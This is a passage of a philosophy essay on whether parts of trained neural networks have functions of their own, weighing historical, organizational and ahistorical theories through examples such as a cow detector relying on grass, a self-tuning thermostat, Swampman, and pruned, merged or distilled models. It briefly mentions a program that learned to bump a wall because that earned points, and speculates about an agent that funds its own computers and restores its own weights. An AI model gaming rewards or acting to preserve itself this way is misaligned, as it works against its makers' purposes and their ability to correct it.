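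This criterion gives a mixed result for a trained network. The company's purpose is enough to explain why the network as a whole is for finding cows, but we also need the photographs and the feedback to explain why one of its units came to serve that purpose by responding to grass. The engineers chose the photographs, but not because they contained grass.

Someone who thinks that all of a network's functions are borrowed can appeal to users instead of designers. Dong and Piccinini (2024), in *Rethinking Functions*, hold that an artifact's function is its regular contribution to its users' goals, even if its inventors made it by trial and error or by accident. On this view, a circuit can have a function even if nobody knows it exists. But its function will change with the users. If the company sells the cow network to someone who wants to find pasture, the grass unit's response to an empty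 meadow becomes a success, even though the weights have not changed.

This account also gives no function to the habit of bumping into the wall, because nobody wants the program to do that. Yet the program has the habit because bumping earned points, and an engineer trying to remove it needs to know this. The makers' purposes can't explain the habit, since it works against them. If a theory of function is supposed to explain why a part is there, it needs to count what training rewarded as well as what people wanted.

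### What breeders want and what they select

In selective breeding, a trait's selected effect can exist alongside a person's purpose. García-Valdecasas and Deacon (2023), in *Biological functions are causes, not effects*, emphasise that breeding differs from natural selection because the breeder has a goal that determines which traits are useful, while an ecosystem has no goal. Alfred Russel Wallace, who independently discovered natural selection, complained to Darwin in 1866 that comparing it to breeding made it sound as if nature actively chose.

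Training resembles breeding in that people choose the target. But a breeder's goal doesn't fully determine what breeding selects for. Suppose a farmer wants butter but breeds from the cows that give the most milk. One cow gives 30 litres a day with 3 per cent fat, and another gives 22 litres with 5 per cent. The second cow produces more fat, about 1.1 kilograms to the first cow's 0.9, but the farmer breeds from the first. After many generations, the herd has the udders it has because earlier udders produced a large volume of milk, so their selected effect is milk volume, even though the farmer wanted butter.

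The farmer can have a purpose for the product without knowing which genes or glands made the difference, just as an engineer can without knowing which circuits lowered the loss. The parts can still acquire functions through selection, even when someone has a purpose for the whole. That purpose and those functions can set different standards, as when labellers mark toy cows as cows but the company wants only real ones.

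One remaining difference between breeding and training is that udders already had the function of feeding calves before anyone bred cows, while an ordinary network has no such earlier history. All the feedback that shaped the network measured success by a target that people had set.

### Whether human purposes are borrowed too

Dennett argued in the 1980s that borrowed purposes are nothing special, because human purposes are borrowed too. In one of his examples, a vending machine built to accept American quarters is moved to Panama, where a local coin has the same weight, size and metal. The machine now accepts the local coins, and accepting an American quarter counts as a mistake, although nothing inside the machine has changed. Dennett agrees with Millikan that the machine's function on its first day there depends on whether someone picked it because it could detect the local coins.

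Most philosophers readily accept that a vending machine's purposes derive from people's, so Dennett considers a more capable machine. He describes a robot built to carry its designer, asleep in a capsule, until the year 2401. The robot has to find energy, escape dangers, make its own plans and perhaps form alliances with other robots, and some of its projects may be bad for its designer. Dennett's opponents would say that all its purposes still derive from the designer's. But on the view of evolution that Dawkins made popular, our bodies are survival machines that natural selection built for our genes. Dennett concludes that if the robot's purposes are borrowed because of where they came from, so are ours. If ours are real anyway, then a network's purposes can't be ruled out just because they are derived.

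*Defending Non-Derived Content* (2006) finds several different conclusions in Dennett's discussion and argues that he establishes none of them for the contents of thoughts. It lists among them the claims that humans have only derived intentionality (intentionality is the philosophical term for being about something) and that there is no distinction between derived and original intentionality. These two claims are hard to reconcile, since calling something derived means little if nothing is original.

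Nanay objects that natural selection doesn't give things functions as straightforwardly as a designer does. My heart is supposedly for pumping because selection favoured my ancestors' hearts, so we need to know what makes my heart the same type of thing as theirs. If the answer is that they have the same function, the explanation is circular. The answer can't be shape, because a malformed heart is still a heart. It can't be shared descent either, because an eagle's wing descends from an ancient amphibian's foreleg but isn't a foreleg. Nanay thinks we can exclude the foreleg only by mentioning what each limb was selected for, which makes the explanation circular again.

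This objection proves too much, because it would count against every theory that explains the function of hearts by selection, not just against Dennett's comparison. A selected-effects theorist can also reply that wings and forelegs belong to one line of descent, and that their function changed when selection began to favour something else.

A better reply to Dennett is that only something with purposes can pass them on. The robot protects its passenger because a person wanted to wake up in 2401. Nobody wanted hearts to pump, and Dennett himself insists that natural selection has no foresight and represents nothing. It can therefore have produced creatures with purposes without passing on any of its own. On this view, human purposes are original, and a robot's may still be derived from them. Dennett answers that the chain has to start somewhere, and that if any purposes are original, natural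 selection's are. But we can compare what the robot does with what someone wanted, while there is no such wish to compare with what the heart does.

The reply doesn't show that all of a trained network's functions are borrowed from its makers, though. The company wanted a network that finds cows, so the network as a whole is like the robot. But nobody had a wish about the grass unit that its behaviour could match, and in this respect the unit is more like a heart.

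Dennett and Millikan also disagree about how definite such functions are. In *Reading Mother Nature's Mind*, Millikan traces the disagreement to Dennett's view that we understand both natural and human design by interpreting purposes, which always leaves some freedom in the interpretation. Unlike evolution, a training run can leave a complete record, which should reduce that freedom but wouldn't remove it in the case of the cow network.

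### Systems that keep themselves going

Philosophers who hold organizational theories of function look at what a system does for itself rather than at where its purposes came from. According to Saborido, Mossio and Moreno (2011), in *Biological Organization and Cross-Generation Functions*, a trait's function is what it contributes to maintaining an organisation that in turn maintains the trait. For example, a heart's pumping keeps the body alive, and the body keeps the heart alive. Mossio, Saborido and Moreno (2009) regard living things as the most typical systems to which these theories apply. The idea has older roots in Kant, who held, on Hannah Ginsborg's interpretation as described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that organisms differ from complicated artifacts in that they regenerate and reproduce. Garson objects that organizational theories also fit many simple systems that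 nobody would call alive.

Maley and Piccinini, in *The Ontology of Functional Mechanisms*, base functions on contributions to organisms' goals. On this account, a network's parts can have functions, but only because the network serves living things. On an organizational account, the parts have functions of their own only if the network helps to maintain itself. Piccinini's *Function Drives Structural Development* presents the two approaches as complementary.

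It is hard to specify which contributions count on the goal-contribution account. Dong and Piccinini suggest that a contribution is regular enough if natural selection could act on it. In a comment on their article, Fabian Hundertmark objected that this may give things functions they could never perform. A womb would have the function of releasing eggs, for example, because releasing eggs would be useful. The same problem would arise for networks, since countless things would help a network's users if one of its units did them.

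Capraru, in *Teleological functional explanations*, adds a requirement about goals to a theory based on history. He wants one analysis to cover functions that come from evolution and from human intentions. The habit of bumping into the wall would meet the historical requirement, but it isn't clear whose goal it would have to serve.

García-Valdecasas and Deacon attack selected-effects theories more generally. They argue that natural selection is only a passive filter on traits. Organisms do the physical work of building and maintaining those traits, and they produce the surplus of variants that selection needs. The two therefore want to define function as the work an organism does, moment by moment, against its constant tendency to break down. For example, we could compare the work a mammal does to stay warm with the rate at which it loses heat through its skin.

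The complaint about filters applies poorly to gradient descent, which builds circuits itself and needs no surplus of rejected networks. García-Valdecasas and Deacon also argue that selected-effects theories lead to a regress, because each trait gets its function from the success of an earlier trait that was already functioning. But an effect can contribute to a trait's success before it is a function. A unit's response to pandas made the right answer more probable before the unit had any function, which was enough for training to strengthen the unit's connection.

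Their point about benefit is harder to answer. They think a function must benefit something, which may be the organism itself or a larger group, as when a worker bee dies defending its colony. Nothing is good or bad for the panda network. If it labelled every panda wrongly, its makers might be annoyed, but the network would be in no danger of falling apart. If having a purpose of one's own requires having something at stake, this network has no such purpose, however training shaped its parts.

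### Whether use and retraining keep a model going

One might reply that a language model does have something at stake. If its answers are good, customers pay for it, the company can afford the computers that run it, and the model stays in use. If its answers get worse, the company may delete it. This looks like the loop in which the heart keeps the body alive and the body keeps the heart alive.

But the same loop exists for can openers. As Dong and Piccinini observe, companies whose products work well keep making copies of them, while others go out of business. If staying on the market were enough to give a product purposes of its own, a can opener would have them. The loop mainly maintains the business, so on an organizational theory the model's answers might have a function within the company, roughly as an organ has one within a body. A cow also depends on the farmer who feeds her, but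 she digests the food and heals her own cuts. A model does nothing comparable. The chips that hold its weights may have to recharge their memory cells many times a second, but they do this whatever the weights are.

Retraining with weight decay comes closer. If the one-weight network whose correct output is 3 is trained with a step size of 0.1, and training also shrinks the weight by 5 per cent at every step, the weight settles at 2.4. There, decay removes 0.12 at each step and feedback from the error adds 0.12 back. If the feedback stopped and the decay continued, the weight would halve in about 14 steps. Circuits that survive weight decay in a larger network persist in the same way.

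This is a real loop, but it leaves out most of what maintains the circuit. The heart supplies blood to the cells that repair it, whereas the circuit does nothing to maintain the training program or the computer that runs it, and can't restart them if someone switches them off. An AI agent that earned money, rented its own computers and restored its weights after a fault would be a much better candidate for self-maintenance. Its purposes might then count as its own even if people had given them to it.

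### A thermostat that tunes itself

If feedback during training gives a network functions, it might do the same for a much simpler device. Suppose that a householder sets a thermostat to 20 degrees, but the radiator stays hot after the heater switches off, so the room always gets 1.5 degrees warmer than it was at that moment. The thermostat treats its switching point as an adjustable number. After each heating cycle it calculates the squared difference between the room's peak temperature and 20, and takes a step of gradient descent with a step size of 0.1. Raising the switching point by a degree raises the peak by a degree, so each step lowers the switching point by a fifth of the error:

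| Heating cycle | Heater switches off at | Room peaks at | Change to the switching point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.00 | 21.50 | −0.30 |
| 2 | 19.70 | 21.20 | −0.24 |
| 3 | 19.46 | 20.96 | −0.19 |
| After many cycles | 18.50 | 20.00 | 0 |

Nobody chose 18.5, and nobody needs to know that the thermostat has settled on it. Unlike an ordinary thermostat, this one has changed its own behaviour because of how that behaviour turned out. The theories give different verdicts on its new switching point:

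| Theory | Does the switching point have a function? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Cummins | Yes, with or without tuning | It contributes to keeping the room at 20 |
| Millikan | Yes, a derived one | The tuning mechanism has a function that comes from people |
| Garson, Kingsbury | No | There is no population and no copying |
| Shea | Yes | Feedback from earlier cycles stabilised it |
| Saborido and colleagues | No | The thermostat doesn't maintain itself |
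| Dong and Piccinini | Yes, with or without tuning | It helps someone stay warm |

Dretske's account also seems to apply. A reading of 18.5 now indicates that the room will reach 20 if the heater stops, and it controls the switch because it indicates this. But the manufacturer connected the sensor to the heater, so learning has recruited only that reading, not the whole sensor.

On Shea's theory, a thermostat that adjusts its own switching point has a function of its own, because past results explain its setting. If the householder replaced the radiator with one that overshot by half a degree, the switching point would move to 19.5 without anyone noticing the problem. Some people will think that a theory has gone wrong if it gives a thermostat its own function, but on Shea's theory having a function doesn't require having wishes or interests. The usual intuition about thermostats comes from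 devices that can't adjust themselves in this way.

Garson's theory preserves the intuition, but only because the thermostat has a single adjustable setting, which has nothing to compete with. If we added a second setting that corrected for cold weather, the two would compete to correct the same error, as circuits can, and might count as a tiny population. It would be strange if a thermostat's settings could have functions only when there was more than one.

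Butlin's conditions for having a goal are harder to apply, because we can describe a heating cycle, like a language model's answer, in two ways. The thermostat resembles a player at a slot machine if we treat the cycle as one choice of a switching point followed by one score, but it looks more like an agent if we treat the cycle as a series of moments at which the heater can stay on or go off. It would be awkward if our choice of description determined whether the thermostat had a goal.

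The organizational verdict is reasonable if the question is whether anything matters to the thermostat, since a cold room does it no harm. But the verdict is the same for the tuned thermostat and an ordinary one, so it can't explain why the heater now switches off at 18.5.

Even on Shea's account, the thermostat's target comes from the householder, although feedback sets the switching point. Suppose a faulty dial sends 25 to the tuning mechanism when the householder selects 20. The switching point will settle at 23.5 and the room will reach 25. By the standard of the feedback that shaped it, the switching point is working correctly, but in every heating cycle it fails to serve the purpose it inherited from the householder.

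## Copied, frozen and hand-set weights, and whether history should matter

If past feedback gives the parts of a network their functions, two networks with the same weights but different histories can differ in function. They would give the same answer to every picture, but a unit in one could be for detecting pandas while the matching unit in the other was for nothing. Many critics think this kind of consequence is the worst problem for historical theories, though their examples usually involve a person rather than a network.

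### Swampman

In 1987 Donald Davidson imagined that particles collide by accident and form an exact physical duplicate of him, called Swampman. Swampman has no ancestors or childhood, but he talks just as Davidson did, and Davidson's friends and family don't notice the substitution. On a selected-effects theory, Swampman's heart is not for pumping blood, because no earlier heart's pumping explains why it exists. If what a thought is about also depends on functions, he has no thoughts about anything. Boorse had used a similar example against Wright in 1976. He imagined a population of rabbits that came into existence by chance, and claimed that we could still say what their parts are for.

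Millikan accepts that Swampman's parts have no functions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she and Neander argue that our reactions to such cases can't refute a theory about the real nature of something. People in 1700 would have called a liquid water if it looked and tasted like water, even if it consisted of different molecules. They would have been wrong, although nobody at the time could have explained why. We may be making the same sort of mistake when we say that Swampman's heart has a function.

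This reply shows that our intuitions can be wrong, but it doesn't show that the hidden nature of functions is history. To support that second claim, Millikan argues that theories based on what a thing can do now fail for things that can't perform their functions.

Dretske tried to weaken the intuition by imagining a storm in a junkyard that happens to assemble a duplicate of his old Tercel, except that the needle of its "gas gauge" doesn't follow the amount of gas in its "tank". He thinks we have no grounds for saying that the gauge is broken, though we want to, because nobody designed it to measure anything. Neander adds that in nature anything as intricate as an eye has a history of selection, so we get used to inferring functions from appearances, and the habit misleads us in imaginary cases.

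Swampman also raises a question about consciousness that has little to do with functions. Many philosophers think an exact duplicate of a conscious person would be conscious too. If so, a red flag would seem red to Swampman, and it is hard to see how it could if none of his states were about anything. A small picture classifier made by chance doesn't raise this worry, so it is a better test of what we think about functions alone.

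### By chance, by hand and by compiler

Suppose that each of the four weights in the panda network can take any of 101 values, from −5 to 5 in steps of 0.1. A program that picks the weights at random has one chance in 101⁴, or about 104 million, of picking the ones that training produced. Nobody will ever meet Swampman, but this could really happen. (For a network with 1,000 weights of 16 bits each, the chance is about 1 in 10⁴⁸¹⁶.)

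How the lucky network came to be in use matters. If a programmer generates hundreds of millions of random networks and keeps one because it recognises pandas, that ability helps explain why the network is there, and on at least some historical theories it could have a function. The true equivalent of Swampman is an untested network produced in a single random draw.

The forum post *Teleosemantics & Swampman* compares Swampman with gas particles that happen to spell out "1+1=2". Both have a structure that looks optimised, but no process of optimisation produced it. The post treats this as a choice between two ideas of optimisation, one based on structure and the other on history. This helps describe the disagreement, but we still need to know what each idea is useful for.

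Someone could also write the weights deliberately. Kundu (2026), in *Same Fix, Different Weights*, asked the language model Claude Opus 5.5 to do this, following an earlier study by Takehi and colleagues that used GPT-6 Astra. In one experiment, Claude was given the rules of Go on a small board but could not run the network it was writing. It produced a network with 1.48 million weights that won between 85 and 94 per cent of 128 games against each of three trained opponents, though these were much weaker than those in the earlier study. Claude also repaired a trained network that was supposed to drive a car up a hill but never succeeded. After a single set of edits, the network succeeded in all 1,024 attempts.

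No feedback from games shaped the Go network's weights, so on Shea's account its parts have no functions of their own. On Millikan's, they can have derived functions, because Kundu wanted a network that could play Go and used Claude to get one. Some of the other networks might even have direct functions. Kundu reports that the networks Claude wrote or repaired for simple control tasks all implement controllers found in textbooks. Textbooks presumably include those controllers because earlier ones worked, so a newly written one could belong to a family of copies in Millikan's sense even though nobody trained it.

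*A Programming Paradigm for Fuzzy Functions* (2026) describes a compiler that does similar work. The compiler is a network that turns a written request, such as one for a program that reports important lines in a computer's log, into a small set of weights for a second, fixed network. The new weights needn't have had any feedback on this request, but the compiler learned from ten million examples of other requests. The weights can therefore have a derived function, like the chameleon's new colour. The chance-made network lacks even a derived function, because a random number program's only function is to produce random numbers.

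### Copying, pruning, merging and distillation

Companies usually copy a trained model's file to many servers. Cappelen and Dever distinguish an AI system as an abstract mathematical structure, which has no location and never begins to exist, from the physical things that implement it. A trained network and a network that got the same weights by chance are the same abstract structure, so if history gives networks functions, those functions must belong to the implementations. Butlin likewise says that his claims about agency concern implementations. But then each copy on a server is a new implementation that nobody has trained.

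Copied weights easily fit Millikan's notion of a copy, because if a weight had been 0.7 instead of 0.6 in the original file, it would be 0.7 on every server. A direct function also requires that the copies exist partly because of what earlier members of the family did. The copies meet this requirement if the company copied the file because the model passed its tests. Copies of a panda detector that helped the model pass can then have the same function as the original. Parts that made no difference to the test results are copied too, but copying doesn't give them a function.

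The company may have trained only one model, in which case it didn't select that model over another. Buller distinguishes strong and weak versions of the historical theory by the role they give selection. On the weak version, which he prefers, a trait can have a function because it helped earlier bearers to reproduce, even if it was never selected over an alternative. Copying a single successful model fits the weak version much better than the strong one.

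Other common procedures, such as pruning, change the weights. A developer prunes a network to make it smaller and faster, often by deleting the weights closest to zero. A weight of 0.05 from a unit with activity 40 adds 2 to the total at the next unit, while a weight of 0.5 from a unit with activity 1 adds only 0.5. Pruning by size deletes the first weight and keeps the second. It selects for size, like Sober's toy, and many useful weights survive only because useful weights tend to be large. If the developer instead tests each weight by removing it, and keeps those whose removal raises the loss most, the remaining weights survive because of what they do.

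Pruning can also create the competition that Garson looks for. If the developer keeps only the thousand largest weights, each one that stays takes a place from another. There is no such competition when the developer keeps every weight above 0.01, because whether one weight stays doesn't depend on the others.

Merging two networks usually means averaging their corresponding weights, which can destroy what both of them learned. Suppose a network's first inner unit responds to black and white fur and has a weight of 2 to "panda", while its second responds to wheels and has a weight of −2. Swapping the two units, along with all their connections, doesn't change the network's answers. (Kundu used networks reshuffled this way to check Claude's readings.) But if we average the original with the swapped version, each unit responds half to fur and half to wheels. Its weight to "panda" is (2 − 2)/2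 = 0, so the merged network can't distinguish a panda from a bus.

Developers therefore tend to merge models that started from the same trained model, because their units are more likely to match. A circuit that both models inherited can survive the merger and keep its function. A weight of 0.6 that is the average of 0.8 and 0.4 is a harder case, because no feedback ever acted on a network in which it was 0.6. A child also has two parents, but each of the child's genes is normally a copy of one parent's gene, not an average of both. If the developer tests several merged models and keeps the best, that choice can give the merged circuits a new history of success.

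In distillation, a developer trains a new network, the student, to reproduce the outputs of an old one, the teacher. The teacher's history helps to explain what the student does, as with the copy in the door game. But the student may use quite different units, so its parts needn't be copies of the teacher's.

Distillation can also make a teacher's error the correct answer for its student. Suppose the teacher was trained on images in which cows were always on grass, and it gives an image of an empty meadow a 0.9 probability of showing a cow. If the student's training set includes empty meadows with the teacher's outputs as targets, the student's loss is lowest when it also outputs 0.9. That output is right by the standard of the student's feedback, even though it was wrong by the standard of the teacher's labels. The student still fails to do what the company wanted, so its derived function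 differs from its own function.

### Whether a frozen model's functions lapse

Most developers stop changing a model's weights before they release it. This is awkward for Godfrey-Smith's modern-history theory, which says that a part's function depends only on recent selection. Feedback stops maintaining a frozen model's weights when training ends, so perhaps its parts gradually become vestiges, like the emu's wings, even though the model still works perfectly.

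When a stored file changes by accident, servers restore the old value whether the change was harmful, harmless or an improvement, so this correction is not selection against harmful changes.

One possible answer is Schwartz's proposal, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that when a trait stops varying for a time, it keeps its function as long as it is still useful. A frozen model has no variation, so it would keep its functions while it remained useful. But a model is usually useful to people, and if their purposes decide whether the function continues, it is unclear whether the function is the model's own.

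A better answer is to measure "recent" by rounds of selection instead of years. The genes of an embryo frozen for twenty years still have their functions, because no generations have passed in which those genes could become useless. A frozen model has had no further rounds of feedback either, so its last round still counts as recent.

During training, weight decay gives us a way to calculate how recent the relevant feedback is. If decay removes 5 per cent of a weight at every step and feedback replaces it, the share of the weight that comes from the last n steps is

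1 − 0.95ⁿ

This is about half after 14 steps, 90 per cent after 45 and 99 per cent after 90. Real training usually shrinks weights much more slowly, but the same calculation applies. In a network of this kind, the feedback that explains a weight's present size is recent, and freezing the network preserves the result.

Some models keep changing while people use them. *Learning Long Context at Inference* describes a method that adjusts some layers in the last quarter of a language model after every 1,000 tokens it reads, based on how well the model predicted them. On a modern-history theory, those layers could gain functions partway through a long document while the rest of the model kept its old ones.

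Butlin counts a frozen reinforcement learner as an agent because it still acts as it does as a result of having learned what its actions lead to. He prefers this view to one that requires an agent to be able to learn, on which the system would stop being an agent when its training ends. He also accepts that Swampman would not be an agent at first, because nothing Swampman does would yet result from learning.

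*The Necessity of Learning for Agency* (Räz 2016) describes a game in which an attacker shows an arrow before moving left or right, and a defender must move the same way. A defender with the correct responses built in blocks every attack from the start. Räz denies that it has even a simple form of agency, both because its designers settled its responses and because it will never be able to learn any. Only the second reason applies to a frozen network, which learned its responses but can't learn new ones. A chance-made network attached to a training program can learn new responses but didn't learn the ones it has. Butlin's answer requires us to treat the origin of the responses as more important than the ability to learn. This is reasonable if we want to explain what the network does now, since an ability to learn that it never uses again makes no difference to its answers.

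### Theories that need no past

Some philosophers conclude that leaving history out would be simpler. On Nanay's modal theory, a trait has the function of doing something if doing it *would* contribute to the organism's inclusive fitness. A diseased heart is for pumping because its owner would be better off if it pumped. Nanay also applies the theory to the inner states that guide actions. To pick up a cup, you have to represent its location, size and weight. On his view, an inner state represents these properties if carrying information about them would contribute to your fitness.

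Networks have no inclusive fitness, so we would have to replace it with another standard of success, such as giving correct labels. The panda unit in the network made by chance would then have a function immediately. But we would have chosen that standard ourselves, and a different choice would give the unit a different function.

The philosopher Timothy Schroeder argues that a part has the function of doing something if a feedback system is steering it towards doing that. However the panda unit originated, it would have a function while the training program was correcting it and would lose that function when training stopped. It would be odd if releasing a finished model removed the functions of its parts.

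On Cameron Buckner's forward-looking account of content, what an inner state represents depends on what the system would come to track better by detecting and correcting its own errors. Suppose a network relies on grass to find cows but would learn to use their shape if it detected the errors that relying on grass causes. We could then say that it already represents cows, but badly. The same would be true of a network whose weights were set by chance, if it could learn in this way. It is unclear what the account implies about a frozen network, which can't learn anything further, unless we imagine training it again. The account also makes content depend on which pictures come next, because the network would learn about shape from cows on beaches but might never improve if it saw only more cows on grass.

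Hundertmark (2023), in *The Dilemma of Ahistorical Teleosemantics*, presents a problem for theories like Nanay's and Schroeder's. These theories rely on what some part of a system is disposed to do, which usually depends on its surroundings. A sugar cube wrapped in plastic film is still soluble, because the film only prevents it from dissolving, but a knight arguably isn't vulnerable while he is wearing armour. So we have to decide whether an inner state's surroundings only prevent it from doing what it is disposed to do, like the film, or change what it is disposed to do, like the armour.

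If representations are like the armour, they disappear too easily. Schroeder's account requires a visual system that would correct a false representation, but the system can't do so in a completely dark room, where people can still have visual images. Nanay's account requires an inner state that could contribute to its owner's fitness, but an animal in a protected breeding programme may be unable to increase its fitness by anything it does, and it still acts.

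If the surroundings are like the film, the theory has to rely on what would happen in standard conditions, such as good light and healthy eyes. Hundertmark argues that these are the conditions in which everything works as designed, and that design depends on history. The theory would then depend on the past, which it was supposed to do without.

Image scaling illustrates the dilemma. A network receives pictures as numbers, and one program may record brightness from 0 to 1 while another records it from 0 to 255. A network trained on the first scale will usually give nonsense on the second. We can call the second scale the wrong input for that network because it was trained on the first. For the chance-made network, neither scale is the right one. We could choose the scale on which it recognises pandas, but only because we are interested in pandas.

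A defender of ahistorical theories could look for standard conditions that don't involve history. Hundertmark allows this but asks for an account of those conditions. He thinks it more promising to base functions on what things of a type do, as Piccinini does, though we then need to say what makes something a member of the type. Garson argues more broadly in *There Are No Ahistorical Theories of Function* that all the main supposedly ahistorical theories refer to history somewhere. For example, one appeals to what is statistically typical and another to a species' natural habitat, but a single network made by chance isn't typical of anything and has no habitat.

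The theories give these verdicts on the panda unit in a chance-made network that nobody has yet trained or used:

| Theory | Does the unit have a function or represent pandas? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Cummins | Yes | It contributes to the network's ability to label pandas |
| Millikan | No | It isn't a copy, and nothing produced it for this purpose |
| Garson, Shea | No | No past effect explains why it is there |
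| Nanay | Only if we replace fitness with another standard | A network has no inclusive fitness |
| Schroeder | Not until training begins | Nothing is regulating it |
| Buckner | Only if the network can correct its errors | What it represents depends on what it would learn |
| Dong and Piccinini | Not until it regularly helps someone | Functions are contributions to organisms' goals |

### Whether history is idle

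Hundertmark mentions critics who complain that, on historical theories, what a state represents has no causal power. The complaint is easy to state for a network, because a computer calculates the output from the picture and the weights without using any information about how the weights got their values. If we know the weights, learning that they came from training rather than chance won't improve our predictions of the output.

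Some philosophers go further and argue that science should classify things only by their causal powers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that biology would then have to count Swampman's kidneys as kidneys and exclude those of many people on dialysis. Biologists use other categories that depend on history, such as offspring and species. This is a good reply to the general argument, but it doesn't show that we need historical categories for networks.

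The best reason to consider a network's history is that we often want to know why it has the parts it has. If we train another panda network from a new random start, we can expect it to develop something that detects pandas too, but if we run the random number program again, we should expect a useless network. The original two networks had identical weights, so we could learn this only from their histories.

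We also need history to tell damage from mere change, as with the unit that came to respond to wheels. If an accident changes the panda unit's weight from 2 to −2 in both networks, only the trained network has broken. The other network, like Dretske's accidental car, could count as broken only by its owner's standards.

Hundertmark also complains that we often don't know the relevant history. Kundu's results suggest that the weights can reveal some of it. Claude recognised all ten untrained networks as untrained, and it identified three of four Atari games from the weights of networks that had learned to play them. But it did badly on questions about training data. When asked which language each of three small language models had trained on, it answered "English" in all 15 attempts, although only one of them had trained on English. Our two panda networks have identical files, so we could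 tell them apart only from a record of how each was made.

The difference between the two networks may also not last long. If we give the chance-made network the training with 5 per cent decay, feedback has to keep replacing what decay removes. After 90 steps, 99 per cent of each surviving weight comes from that feedback, and on Shea's account the panda unit now has a function. If the weights started at the values where decay and feedback balance, they will have barely changed. The unit would have gained a function without the network behaving differently, much as a woman becomes an aunt when her sister has a child.
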